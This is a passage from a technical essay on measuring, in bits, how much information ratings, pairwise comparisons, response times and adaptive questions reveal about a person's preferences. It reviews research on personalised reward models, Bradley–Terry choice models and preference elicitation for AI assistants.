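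Shenfeld and colleagues tested the method on 28 volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT. Each volunteer compared 15 pairs of responses so that PReF could learn their weights. They then compared 15 more pairs, each with an ordinary GPT-4o response and a personalised one, without knowing that anything had changed. They chose the personalised response 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 77%. Some volunteers almost always chose it, while others showed little preference. The personalised responses were revisions of the ordinary ones, and the study did not compare them with responses revised to suit somebody else, so part of the gain may have come from the revising.

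The number of base functions people need is the closest this work comes to measuring the length of a description. With 40 answers per user, Shenfeld and colleagues found little benefit from using more than six. Six weights at 3 bits each would be only 18 bits. But the users in that test were again simulated, this time by GPT-4o from the profiles of real people, and a language model's impression of a person may well vary in fewer ways than the person does. Each extra base function also adds a weight to estimate from the same 40 answers, which puts larger sets of functions at a disadvantage.

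### What happened with real people's comparisons

The profiles came from PRISM, a dataset of conversations in which 1,500 people from 75 countries gave feedback on the responses of 21 language models. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) used the real feedback from PRISM. Its method resembles PReF, except that a person's weights cannot be negative and must add up to one. It learned the base functions from 643 people and then fitted weights for another 643, who averaged fewer than four training examples each. Across both groups, LoRe predicted 71.0% of choices correctly, compared with 62.5% for a pooled model.

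The 71% has not held up. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, found that LoRe's released code stored the preferred response as plain text and the rejected one as a list, with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could tell them apart by punctuation. When they fixed the fault, accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the ready-made reward model that LoRe builds on. They report that private correspondence with LoRe's developers indicates the same fault affected the published accuracies.

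A separate set of tests supports the same conclusion. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on PRISM using a small language model. The pooled model predicted 60.1% of choices correctly, LoRe 60.0%, and the paper's own method, VRF, 61.8%. VRF represents each person by a range of plausible weights, which is wider when the person's answers are few or inconsistent, and relies less on uncertain estimates. For simulated users with very diverse tastes, VRF's lead over the pooled model was larger, at 95.3% to 90.4%.

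Before any prediction, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about which of two responses a person preferred. The log loss that Lee and colleagues report for VRF on PRISM measures how much probability VRF gave to the choices people made. It implies that VRF's predictions removed about 0.08 bits of that uncertainty. This reduction includes everything the model had learned from other people as well as from the person herself.

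Eldagla and colleagues designed Reward Basis Decomposition to separate those two contributions. Each person's weights are the sum of a population part, which is the same for everybody, and an individual part. Setting the individual parts to zero shows how much they contribute to accuracy. For 200 people from the Community Alignment dataset, with a median of 225 comparisons each, this changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Restricting the test to people with at least 250 comparisons made no difference. For new users, fitting individual weights from five comparisons gave 65.4% accuracy, compared with 66.6% from treating them as average, and accuracy was still lower with fifty comparisons. The researchers found no reliable benefit from individual weights on PRISM either.

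Because a null result could reflect a poor method, Eldagla and colleagues also tested theirs on preferences they had planted. They split PRISM's users into two groups and altered the data to give the groups opposite tastes. Accuracy rose from 54% to 83%, so the method can find strong individual differences with about 15 comparisons per person. It could still miss weaker differences, or ones that the underlying reward model does not represent in a usable form. That model comes from pooled training, which does little to preserve distinctions on which people disagree. No choice of weights can recover a distinction that the model's description of the responses has lost, because of the data-processing inequality.

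These comparisons may also reveal little about individual tastes, because often one of the two responses is simply better and nearly everyone prefers it. Low accuracy on PRISM shows that a few weights fitted to this kind of data predict little more about a person than the population prior does, not that people's preferences are simple.

The pool of other people can also be too uniform. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) proves that low-rank methods can learn efficiently when the users' weights together cover every direction in which a change of score could alter the best response. If no one in the pool cares how much jargon a medical answer contains, no number of their choices will provide evidence about how to score jargon. When the condition holds, the total loss from bad recommendations stays below a fixed limit no matter how long the system runs, but when it fails, the worst-case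 loss grows logarithmically with the number of interactions for any learning method in a broad class. The proof assumes that each user's best response beats the second-best by a clear margin. It also covers a fixed set of users, so it gives no guarantee for a newcomer who cares about something that everyone in the pool ignores.

### Complex values and rare preferences

That newcomer illustrates, on a small scale, a larger objection. Eliezer Yudkowsky and other writers on AI risk have argued that human values have many separate parts, that no simple formula generates them, and that leaving out just one part can ruin the result, as in a future with every pleasure but no novelty. On this view, six or eight base functions describe how someone likes her emails written but leave out most of what she cares about.

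The objection is strongest for preferences that are rare and matter a lot. Suppose one patient in 1,000 refuses blood transfusions on religious grounds. Averaged across all patients, the answer to a question about transfusions carries only 0.011 bits, so a method that chooses base functions by how much disagreement they explain will discard this preference long before it discards a taste for bullet points. But when a patient does refuse, her answer carries 10 bits, and getting her preference wrong could harm her more than any other mistake the assistant makes.

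Complexity that people share doesn't lengthen the description of any one person's preferences. A dislike of endless repetition may be hard to specify, but if nearly everyone has it, it belongs to the population prior, which is counted separately and might take billions of bits.

Rare preferences can go into the description as exceptions. If an assistant had a catalogue of 10,000 unusual preferences, again a made-up number, noting one of them would take 13.3 bits and noting twenty would take at most 266. An exception missing from the catalogue could be written as a sentence of a hundred characters, which would take about 100 bits at Shannon's rate for English. Six weights and twenty exceptions would still fit into a few hundred bits. Rate–distortion theory also works with any measure of how bad a mistake is, so a designer can make a wrongly given transfusion count as much as a million badly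 formatted emails.

This reply is convincing that a description with twenty exceptions is short, but much less convincing about how an assistant would discover those exceptions. Comparisons of writing style will never reveal that a patient refuses blood, so the assistant has to ask, or she has to think to tell it. The reply also assumes that her exceptions are separate. If they interact, so that what she wants in one part of her life depends on what happens in several others, the description starts to approach the length of the table of bundles. None of these studies measured how much real people's preferences interact in this way.

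### Bits that change a decision

*A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* points out that the best decision usually doesn't require full knowledge of a user's preferences. The user's opinion of an outcome that cannot happen doesn't affect the choice, and some relevant opinions matter too little to be worth an assistant asking about.

The value of information is how much an answer is expected to improve a decision, which can differ greatly from the number of bits the answer carries. Suppose an assistant is about to book a seafood restaurant for someone. In this invented example, 95% of people would value the meal at 10 and the rest at 0, while everyone would value an Italian meal at 8. Booking seafood without asking has an expected value of 9.5. Asking first raises it to 9.9, because the people who dislike seafood get the Italian meal. The question is therefore worth 0.4, although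 its answer carries only 0.29 bits on average. Asking whether the person prefers to sit indoors or outdoors would yield a full bit if people split evenly, but it is worth nothing on a night when the terrace is closed.

Chajewska and colleagues built a procedure for choosing questions around this idea. It starts with a population prior, a probability distribution over utilities estimated from earlier patients, and finds the strategy that is best on average. It then evaluates questions of the form "Would you prefer this outcome for certain, or a gamble with a given chance of the best outcome and otherwise the worst?" For each question, it computes the best strategy after either answer and how much better off the patient would be on average. It selects the most valuable question, updates the distribution with the answer, and repeats. It stops when the expected loss from acting on the current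 distribution falls below a chosen threshold.

Chajewska and colleagues prove that, when the utilities are independent of each other, the most valuable question about an outcome always concerns a value at which two strategies are equally good. Only questions about those values need to be considered, even though a utility can take any value between 0 and 1, because locating the patient's utility more precisely on one side of such a value would not change the recommendation. The procedure looks only one question ahead, so it can assign no value to either of two questions whose answers would change the decision together but not separately.

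Doctors used to recommend prenatal tests to all pregnant women over 35. Chajewska and colleagues found that the best choice depended heavily on how a woman felt about a miscarriage and about having a child with Down's syndrome. Her first decision has three options, two tests or no test, so identifying the best one takes at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, of the roughly 81 bits in the full description of her preferences. Finding them may still take several questions, since she may not know which option suits her until someone works through the consequences.

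Value of information also justifies asking about some rare preferences. A question about transfusions yields almost no bits on average, but it is worth asking everyone before an operation because the loss it prevents is so large. The calculation works only when the assistant knows which decision is coming and what could go wrong. An assistant that handles someone's affairs for years faces decisions that neither of them has thought of yet, and each new kind may depend on a different part of the description. The transfusion question has no value while the assistant is booking restaurants, but the patient may be unconscious when the answer is needed.

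## What one rating or comparison reveals

A few hundred bits may be enough to describe one person's preferences, but an assistant has to collect them from her answers, and each answer carries less information than its format allows. A score out of ten can hold up to log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits. For film ratings, the measured lower bound on preference information is about 0.8 bits per rating. A choice between two similar options can carry almost no information.

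### Rating the same film twice

Because nobody can observe a preference directly, Kluver and colleagues compare two ratings that the same person gave the same film at different times. Call her opinion of the film π and her ratings R₁ and R₂. If the ratings have nothing in common except π, anything R₁ reveals about R₂ must come through π. The data-processing inequality then gives

I(R₁;R₂) ≤ I(R₁;π)

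Calculating the left side only requires counting how often each pair of first and second ratings occurs across many people and films. The result is a lower bound on how much information one rating gives about a person's preferences.

Kluver and colleagues applied the method to film ratings that Cosley, Lam and colleagues had collected for *Is seeing believing?*, an experiment with three rating scales. The lower bounds were 0.423 bits per rating on a two-point scale, 0.825 on a six-point scale that ran from −3 to +3 without a zero, and 0.813 on a ten-point scale of half-stars. The bound nearly doubled from two points to six but did not rise further with ten. In simulations by Kluver and colleagues, information also levels off as the scale gets finer, and does so sooner when people rate more noisily.

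The true figures could be well above the bounds. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all opinions are favourable and that every two-point rating is equally likely to be wrong. If each rating is wrong 7.4% of the time, test–retest agreement is 86% and two ratings share 0.423 bits, which is the bound. Each rating then carries 0.62 bits about the opinion behind it, nearly 50% more than the bound.

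The method assumes that her opinion is the only link between the two ratings and that she held the same opinion both times. Any other link makes the calculated figure too high. Cosley and colleagues found that when people saw a predicted rating while rating a film, their own ratings moved towards it, whether or not it was accurate. If the same prediction appears both times, it causes some of the agreement between her ratings, but the calculation counts all of that agreement as preference information. Remembering her earlier score would have the same effect, as would a habit of giving every film at least seven out of ten.

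A change of opinion between ratings does less harm. R₂ is then a noisy copy of her new opinion, which is a noisy copy of the old one, so the inequality still holds for what R₁ revealed at the time, but the bound is looser. An experimenter could look for the more harmful problem by hiding predictions and varying the interval between ratings. If agreement dropped sharply within a few days, the cause would more likely be fading memory of the first score than a change of taste.

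Consistency alone is weak evidence that a rating scale is good. In *Rating support interfaces to improve user experience and recommender accuracy*, Nguyen, Kluver and colleagues showed people examples of their own earlier ratings while they rated new items. This made their ratings more consistent and improved the quality of the data. But seeing the same examples twice could by itself make a person's ratings agree.

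The bounds also include information that an assistant would have anyway. They pool all the films, so two high ratings of a film that nearly everyone loves count as shared information, although the population prior would have predicted both. Nobody has separated this part of the 0.813 bits from the part that is specific to the person.

### An hour of rating films

A finer scale takes longer to use, so Kluver and colleagues propose comparing scales by preference bits per second. They took their timings from *Rating* (Sparling and Sen, 2011), a survey of 348 people. On average, people spent 3.91 seconds per film giving a thumbs up or down, 4.09 seconds with five stars and 5.13 seconds with a 100-point slider. Kluver and colleagues estimate 0.108 bits per second for a two-point scale and 0.188 for a ten-point scale. Sparling and Sen did not time a ten-point scale, but the estimate for it implies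 4.33 seconds per film, which is what interpolating between the stars and the slider on the logarithm of the number of points would give.

At 0.188 bits per second, an hour of ten-point ratings yields about 676 bits, compared with 390 for an hour of thumbs. A person working at 10 bits per second would produce 36,000 bits in that hour, 53 times as many as the ten-point ratings. Much of the gap arises because the scale has only ten options. Even if every score were equally likely and free of noise, one score every 4.33 seconds would carry only 0.77 bits per second.

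The 676 bits are a derived estimate that could be too high or too low. The information per rating is a lower bound, but adding up ratings counts some information twice when the films are similar. An hour at this speed also covers 831 films, which is more than many people could rate from memory. Sparling and Sen divided the time by the number of films on the page, but people rated only 56% of them. Counting only rated films would reduce the hour's total to about 380 bits. That correction is probably too large, since one of the four scales in the survey offered only a "like" button, and people who disliked a film left it blank.

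People can rate films quickly because they have already seen them. In a study by Sparling and Sen, people took about 16 seconds to rate how helpful a product review was, and presumably spent most of that time reading it. If rating an assistant's draft also took 16 seconds and provided as much information as rating a film, an hour of rating would yield about 180 bits.

### What a choice between two options carries

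Suppose an assistant asks a traveller whether she prefers hotel A or hotel B, and beforehand either is equally likely to be the one she truly prefers. The assistant starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. If she picks the hotel she truly prefers with probability p, the uncertainty that remains after her answer is

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

and the comparison has carried 1 − h(p) bits. When p is 0.9, this is the 0.53 bits already given for a yes/no answer with one error in ten. When p is 0.6, it is only 0.03 bits. It takes about eighteen answers of the weaker kind to match one of the stronger. When p is close to one half, 1 − h(p) is roughly 2.9 × (p − ½)², so an answer that is half as far from a coin toss carries a quarter of the information.

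The population prior reduces these figures further. If 90% of travellers prefer hotel A, the same answer with p = 0.9 carries only 0.21 bits.

Choosing between two film titles may take a few seconds, but comparing two drafts of a letter means reading both. If that takes someone a minute and she picks the one she prefers nine times in ten, an hour of comparisons yields at most 32 bits. The minute is an assumption, but at any realistic reading speed, comparing long texts yields far less information per hour than rating films.

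### How much better

Ordinal feedback records which of two responses a person thinks is better. Cardinal feedback also records how much better. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that knowing how much better is sometimes necessary for choosing the model a person prefers. Their proof considers two language models that differ on only two prompts. Model A gives the better response to one prompt, and model B gives the better response to the other. Two people can agree about which responses are better but disagree about which prompt matters more. They will then give identical answers to every comparison, even though one prefers model A and the other prefers model B. No algorithm that sees only these answers can choose correctly for both people, however many answers it has.

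An assistant booking a flight can run into the same problem. Suppose it knows that a passenger prefers a window seat to an aisle seat, and a direct flight to a connecting one. If the direct flight has only aisle seats, the assistant can't tell which flight she would prefer. It could ask her to compare the two complete itineraries, and an ordinal answer would be enough. The proof doesn't rule this out, because it covers only comparisons between responses to the same prompt. But the number of possible combinations grows quickly, and Whitfill and Slocum point out that someone might need weeks to decide which of two language models she prefers overall.

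Instead of only asking people which of two responses they prefer, one study asked how much they would pay to replace one with the other. Five people made over 25,000 such judgements in total, without paying any real money. They reported that naming an amount took 6–10% longer than just choosing.

A model trained on the amounts predicted new amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained on choices alone. Some of that improvement may come from units, because only the first model was trained on amounts of money. A more convincing test used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that people could say which model they preferred overall. Training on amounts identified the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for training on choices.

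With ordinary chatbot training, including the amounts people would pay hardly changed how often the model favoured the preferred response (51.6% with the amounts, 51.1% without). Weighting each case by its amount widened the gap to 56.7% against 52.8%. The model trained on amounts did worse on differences of style, apparently because it concentrated on the cases people cared about most.

None of these results is measured in bits, but the film ratings give a rough idea of the scale: a rating on a six-point scale carried about 0.4 bits more than one on a two-point scale. Rating with five stars instead of thumbs took only 0.18 seconds longer. If an assistant is going to interrupt someone anyway, it should usually ask how strongly they prefer an option as well as which one they prefer.

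### Close or hidden

A tenant choosing between two rental agreements might pick each one half the time because they suit her equally well, or because one has a clause on page nine that she would hate but doesn't notice. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) calls the first choice "hard because close" and the second "hard because hidden". A Bradley–Terry model fitted to her choices would assign the two agreements about the same value in both cases.

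Xing adds two terms to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(η + βΔ))

Here Δ is the difference in value that the tenant would see after considering everything relevant. The multiplier β is her attention, and η is a default, such as a habit of choosing whatever comes first or looks most professional. With β = 1 and η = 0, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. The formula draws on the economic theory of rational inattention, in which people stop examining their options when further effort no longer seems worthwhile. In that theory, β is the inverse of the cost of information. Xing presents the formula as motivated by the theory rather than strictly derived from it.

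If β is zero, her choice doesn't depend on Δ. If she also has no default, she picks each option with probability 1/2. Her answer then has an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for a yes/no answer, but contains no information about her preferences. An assistant that looks for informative questions by choosing those with the least predictable answers may therefore ask about exactly the differences she can't see.

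When attention is low but not zero, the information in an answer is proportional to β². With no default, it is approximately 0.18 × β² × Var(Δ) bits, where Var(Δ) measures how widely the possible differences in value are spread. Low attention, like a small difference in value, keeps the choice probability close to one half, and information depends on the square of the distance from one half. Reducing attention to a tenth makes that distance about ten times smaller, so each answer carries about a hundredth as much information.

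Xing also derives the minimum number of independent answers that anyone would need to tell which of two options is better. If the options differ in value by δ and the chance of a mistake must be at most α, the number n must satisfy

n ≥ 2(1 − 2α)² / (βδ tanh(βδ/2))

where tanh is a function that nearly equals its argument when the argument is small. Take δ = 1 and allow a 5% chance of a mistake. With attention of 1, the bound is 3.5, so at least 4 answers are necessary. With attention of 0.1, at least 325 are. Actual procedures need more. Taking the majority answer would require 11 answers in the first case and about 1,100 in the second, which at five seconds each is an hour and a half of questions about a single pair. Even that assumes independent answers, and a tenant who rereads the same agreement will probably miss the same clause.

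When people's attention varies between pairs, the fitted scores can also put options in the wrong order. Xing gives an example with three options, where A is truly best, B second and C worst. C's faults are obvious only next to B. Suppose people therefore choose B over C 88% of the time, but choose A over B and A over C only 60% of the time each. The majority is right in every pair, but a Bradley–Terry model has to give each option a single score. The 88% pushes B far above C, while the 60% keeps A only slightly above C. Together these outweigh the direct comparison between A and B, so the model ranks B first. More answers of the same kind would make the scores more precise but wouldn't correct the order.

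### A test on Chatbot Arena

A Bradley–Terry model gives each option a single score. It therefore predicts that the log odds of choosing A over B, B over C and C over A add up to zero, as do the log odds around any longer loop. Log odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of choosing one option and the chance of choosing the other, so the prediction can be checked against choice data. Uneven attention usually makes the sum differ from zero.

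Xing looked for such loops in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two language models. The data had 57,477 votes on 64 models, and removing ties and pairs with fewer than 100 decisive votes left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs. Xing found that 4.2% of the variation in the log odds was circular, meaning that no set of scores could reproduce it. If the votes followed a Bradley–Terry model, random noise would make 2.5% of the variation circular on average, and at least 4.2% less than one time in a hundred.

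This is good evidence that no single set of scores fits the votes exactly, but weak evidence that attention is the reason. Attentive voters with stable preferences can produce a loop together if their preferences differ. If one voter ranks three models A, B, C, another B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. Differences between prompts could also produce a loop. Xing acknowledges this and notes that the website chose which models to pair.

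The result depends somewhat on how the analyst treats the data. It holds when the minimum is 50 or 200 votes per pair instead of 100. Counting ties as half a win for each side raises the probability of getting such a result by chance to 6%, and adding pairs with few votes weakens the result further. The circular share was largest for coding prompts, where answers are hard to check, but that could also be due to chance. Mathematical prompts, whose answers are presumably also hard to check, showed no excess.

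Using single scores also lost very little information, about 0.0034 bits per vote, or 0.0013 after a correction for noise. An assistant can gain much more by asking about differences a person can see than by replacing the Bradley–Terry model with one that allows loops. But hidden differences may account for far more lost information than loops do, because a difference that every voter misses doesn't create a loop.

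### What more of the same data cannot settle

Suppose a tenant chooses agreement A over agreement B 60% of the time, which is log odds of about 0.4. She may have full attention and a slight preference for A, with Δ = 0.4. She may have a strong preference, with Δ = 4, and a tenth of the attention. She may be indifferent and tend to pick whichever agreement is on top. She may even prefer B, with Δ = −0.4, and have a default of 0.8 towards A. All four explanations predict the same choices, so a million more choices would give a more precise estimate of the 60% without favouring any of them. Xing proves that, in general, any set of values fits any set of choice probabilities if the defaults are free to vary.

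That result concerns passive data, where the observer does not control how the options appear. An assistant that shuffles the order of the agreements can measure the person's habit of picking the top one and subtract it. Shuffling doesn't help with a preference for confident wording, because the wording stays with the agreement in any position.

*The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) derives a different kind of lower bound on the error rate. It treats feedback as two steps, in which a person first forms a judgement from her values and then expresses it. Her feedback can carry no more information than the more limited step lets through. If she might want any of M equally likely things and her feedback carries at most C bits, an assistant will choose wrongly at least 1 − (C + 1)/log₂ M of the time. With 1,024 possible wants and 4 bits of feedback, it will be wrong at least half the time. Training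 on more labels can help the assistant interpret her feedback but can't increase the information that feedback carries.

The floor drops to 10% if she gives a second, independent piece of feedback about the same want, because the assistant could then have up to 8 bits. Cao's conclusion that more labels cannot help applies when each task involves a new want and comes with one piece of feedback, or when repeated feedback has the same gap, as with the tenant who never sees page nine. More answers do help with stable preferences that she can judge accurately.

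In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) assume an observer who already knows what a person would do in every situation, so further observation would add nothing. The observer tries to separate the person's behaviour into a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a "planner", which represents how she turns wants into actions, including her biases and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that this separation is never unique, because any reward function can be paired with some planner that produces exactly her behaviour.

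A woman who pays for a gym membership and never goes may want to be fit but keep putting it off. She may want only to own a membership, in which case she is behaving perfectly rationally. She may want nothing and act from reflex, or she may want the opposite of everything she seems to want and get every decision wrong. An observer could make each of these explanations fit all her behaviour, including everything she says about the gym.

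The usual way to choose between explanations that fit equally well is to take the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and find that absurd explanations are simpler than sensible ones. An explanation in which she wants nothing and just behaves as she does takes hardly more code than a description of her behaviour. A sensible explanation takes more because it also has to specify her biases. For instance, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to include the size of each such effect. Reversing both her wants and her planner changes the length very little, so we cannot tell what she wants from its opposite by choosing the simplest explanation.

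Armstrong and Mindermann prove that absurd explanations are among the shortest, assuming only a reasonable programming language. They conjecture that sensible explanations are longer, arguing that human judgements of rationality are complicated and variable.

All the explanations predict the same behavior, so an assistant needs to tell them apart only if it tries to do better for her than she does for herself. If she wants to be fit, she would benefit from a reminder on Tuesday evening. If she just likes having the membership, the reminder would annoy her, and if she has forgotten about the membership, she would want the assistant to cancel it.

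### Ways to narrow it down

The time a person takes to choose can be recorded without extra effort and carries information that the choice lacks. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a psychological model in which evidence for one option or the other builds up, with random fluctuations, until it reaches a threshold. Stronger preferences reach the threshold sooner. If a choice between equally good options takes 1 unit of time on average, a preference of strength 3 takes 0.33 units and one of strength 6 takes half as long, 0.17 units. The person picks the better option 99.8% of the time at strength 3 and over 99.999% of the time at strength 6, so telling the two strengths apart from choices alone would take hundreds of repetitions.

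Sawarni and colleagues prove that, when values are a weighted sum of features, the error in learning from choices alone grows exponentially with the strength of the preferences. Adding response times reduces this to polynomial growth. Their method also beat learning from choices alone in tests with images. Text is harder because the recorded time includes reading time, which varies between pairs. *ResponseRank* (2025) cites evidence that response times often track the value differences that models learned from choices alone, which suggests that the link between response time and strength of preference is real.

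Xing measured, in bits, how much information response times add to choices, using an existing experiment on eyesight rather than preference. In it, 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. Each choice carried 0.33 bits about the difference between the bars, but only 0.0001 bits about the size of that difference. The response time added 0.035 bits about the size, roughly a tenth of what the choice carried in total. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when they differed most.

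Response times probably can't reveal a difference that someone has missed completely. A clause that the tenant never notices gives her no evidence for either agreement, so she would take as long to choose between the two as between two that really were equally good. The experiment with the bars didn't test this, because nothing in it was hidden. To find out whether the agreements are close or she has missed a difference, an assistant has to change what she pays attention to, for example by pointing out page nine and asking again.

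An assistant can also learn from different kinds of observation. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) uses a single model to treat demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and emergency stops as choices from different sets of options. If people always chose the best option, every observation would show that one weighted sum of features was at least as large as another. A correction to a route might rule out weights that no comparison of hotels could. Decisions under uncertainty can also be especially revealing. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) studies yes/no decisions in which a person trades one kind of mistake against another. Someone who takes an umbrella when the chance of rain is 20% but not when it is 10% has shown roughly how she weighs getting wet against carrying an umbrella. If she always knew whether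 it would rain, her decisions would reveal much less. The paper shows that greater uncertainty makes the trade-off easier to learn, and that an observer can sometimes recover it exactly even from someone who decides imperfectly.

All these methods rely on assumptions about how wants lead to actions, and Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that they have to. They call these assumptions normative because observation can't establish what counts as a reasonable decision. Xing's model already includes one, that β cannot be negative. This means that making an option better never makes it less likely to be chosen, which rules out the woman who gets every decision wrong.

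People evidently share many assumptions of this kind, since they often agree about what someone else wants and when she is making a mistake. An assistant could adopt the rule of giving more weight to what a tenant says after someone shows her a clause in her lease than to her having signed it without reading it. No record of her choices could prove this rule right, but few tenants would object to it.

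## What questions and free-text answers can add

An assistant that asks a vegetarian to choose between steak and lamb learns almost nothing about her taste in food. Adaptive elicitation is a way to avoid such questions by using a person's earlier answers to work out which question would be most informative next. People can also describe what they want in their own words, and half a minute of typing can convey more than a minute or two of yes/no answers.

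### Choosing the next question

Like the procedure that Chajewska and colleagues built for prenatal tests, adaptive elicitation usually starts from a population prior and picks one question at a time. But it scores each question by bits instead of by how much the answer would improve a decision. The score is the expected information gain, the mutual information between the person's answer and her preferences:

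EIG(question) = H(preferences) − average of H(preferences | answer)

The average weights each possible answer by how likely the assistant thinks it is. The assistant asks the question with the highest gain, then uses Bayes' rule to update its probabilities, giving more weight to preferences that made her answer likely. It then repeats the process.

Suppose an assistant that drafts emails assumes there are four equally likely types of user, who want their emails formal and long, formal and short, casual and long, or casual and short. Its uncertainty about a user's type is 2 bits. "Do you want short emails?" divides the types evenly, so a reliable answer yields 1 bit. "Do you want emails that are both short and casual?" separates one type from the other three and yields 0.81 bits. "Should I correct typing errors?" yields only 0.12 bits if three types say yes 90% of the time and the fourth says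 yes half the time.

If one answer in ten is wrong, the question about length yields 0.53 bits of information. If the user answers "short", the two types who want short emails each have a probability of 45%, and the other two have 5% each. Asking about length again would yield 0.21 bits, assuming a second mistake is independent of the first. Asking about formality would still yield 0.53 bits, so the assistant asks about formality next.

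These gains depend on how well the list of types fits real users. Someone who writes long emails to her mother and short ones to everybody else fits none of the four, but the assistant will still assign her to one of them with growing confidence.

### From film lists to written questions

Rashid, Albert and colleagues, in *Getting to Know You*, applied this kind of reasoning in 2002 to MovieLens, a website that recommends films. New users had to rate ten films before they got any recommendations, and the site showed them ten films per page. People can rate only what they have seen, so the researchers ranked films by the expected number of bits per film shown. This is the chance that a user can rate the film multiplied by the entropy of its ratings. If 40% of users have seen a film and its ratings have an entropy of 2 bits, showing it yields 0.8 bits. An obscure film with an entropy of 2.2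 bits that only 1% have seen yields 0.02. (These are made-up films. The entropy also includes noise in the ratings, so the preference information is lower.)

Ranking by entropy alone failed in a pilot study, where two people each looked through several hundred films before finding ten they could rate. In the main test, with 351 people signing up for the site, those who saw the most popular films first needed 1.9 pages on average, compared with 4.0 for a version of the combined ranking and 7.0 for the site's old, mostly random selection. When Rashid and colleagues replayed the sign-up process using old ratings, the combined ranking led to the most accurate predictions for a given number of films shown, with popularity close behind.

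The replay also showed that more ratings don't always make predictions more accurate. One method looked for films similar to those a user had already rated and collected 57 ratings per person, but its predictions were about as accurate as those from 8 ratings of random films. The researchers suspected that the 57 ratings repeated each other, since someone who has seen one *Star Trek* film has probably seen the others and liked most of them.

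Language models made it possible to ask about anything a person can put into words. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin et al., 2023) tested this on 388 people, who each spent five minutes conveying their preferences. The subjects were which articles they would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and what counts as a valid email address. Some participants answered questions written by GPT-4, which were open-ended, yes/no or about invented examples. Others wrote a paragraph about their preferences or labelled existing examples. GPT-4 then predicted each person's judgements of new cases. Its predictions were often better when it had asked questions, and participants reported that answering them took less effort.

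The researchers told GPT-4 to ask something informative, without calculating any gains. Later methods brought the calculation back. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (2024) used a statistical model to choose questions and a language model to word them, and tested this on about 40 real people per condition. *BED-LLM* (2025) takes its probabilities from the language model and picks the question with the highest expected gain. This greatly improved success at Twenty Questions, but that guessing game doesn't involve anyone's preferences.

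### How much good questions save

*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents CAPE, a method for users about whom an assistant has no data. CAPE first learns from other people's complete profiles which preferences go together. For example, people who want detailed explanations often want worked examples too. It then asks a new user about one preference at a time and uses each answer to update its estimates of all the others. In one example, a user rejects a conversational tone, so CAPE asks next about formal definitions.

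The tests used simulated users with preferences about how an AI model should explain its answers to medical, mathematical and other problems. On the paper's scale, a response written without knowledge of the user scores 0% and one written from the user's full profile scores 100%. After five questions, CAPE averaged 80.8%. A language model trained by reinforcement learning to ask questions averaged 68.5%, and on the mathematical problems it asked every user the same questions.

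But treating every user as average, without asking any questions, scored 75.5%. Five questions therefore closed only about a fifth of the gap between that baseline and full knowledge of the user's preferences. Five adaptively chosen questions did only as well as six random ones. Knowing which preferences tend to occur together mattered more, and without that knowledge, further questions improved only slowly on the population average. Part of the difficulty is that each simulated user cared about only two to four of the 15 preferences CAPE could ask about, so many questions revealed only that the user didn't care.

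Another approach is to choose a whole batch of questions before the user answers any. *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (Schacht, Sheebaelhamd and colleagues, 2026) does this for image generators. Its method chooses questions to maximise Fisher information, which measures how sharply the likely answers would change if the user's weights on different features changed. More Fisher information means a smaller error in the estimated weights. The user was again simulated, with GPT-4.1-mini repeatedly choosing which of four images best matched a description of one of ten styles. The method then correctly predicted about 60% of new choices, compared with 25% for guessing. Its accuracy held up when training choices fell from 300 to 60, while accuracy with randomly selected images got worse.

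Sixty choices is still a lot for identifying one of ten styles, which takes 3.3 bits of information. The simulated user could have typed its description, "Futuristic style with advanced technologies", in 43 characters. Choosing images makes more sense for someone who can't put their taste into words.

*VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) used real people's answers, though from an existing survey. Respondents in the United States and Britain had each answered about 130 questions on religion, politics, ethics and similar subjects. For 848 of them, the software revealed one answer at a time and tried to predict eight others. It chose each question by how much the answer would help predict those eight, so it ignored anything else it might learn about the person. It stopped when the best remaining question was expected to help much less than the first one had been.

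Asking one question provided 44% of the improvement that came from using all the person's answers, and asking two provided 70%. The software stopped after eight questions on average, when it had achieved 94% of the improvement. On a second survey, of 858 Americans, it also stopped after about eight questions but had achieved only 63%.

These are shares of an improvement that seems small. On the first survey, an older adaptive method achieved 42% of it and was 1.65 percentage points less accurate. If both shares refer to the same total, the full questionnaire improved accuracy by only about three percentage points. Xu and colleagues also point out that survey answers are not behaviour, and that general values only weakly predict what people do.

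Two other studies with real participants looked at how people like to be asked. *When and How to Ask* (2026) had participants choose between questions about features (such as a film's genre) and questions about particular items, at different stages of a conversation. Neither kind was best at every stage. The choices show which questions people liked, not necessarily which were informative. In *Elicitive User Interfaces* (2026), reactions to being questioned seemed to vary more between people than between tasks. If so, an assistant also has to learn how each person likes to be asked.

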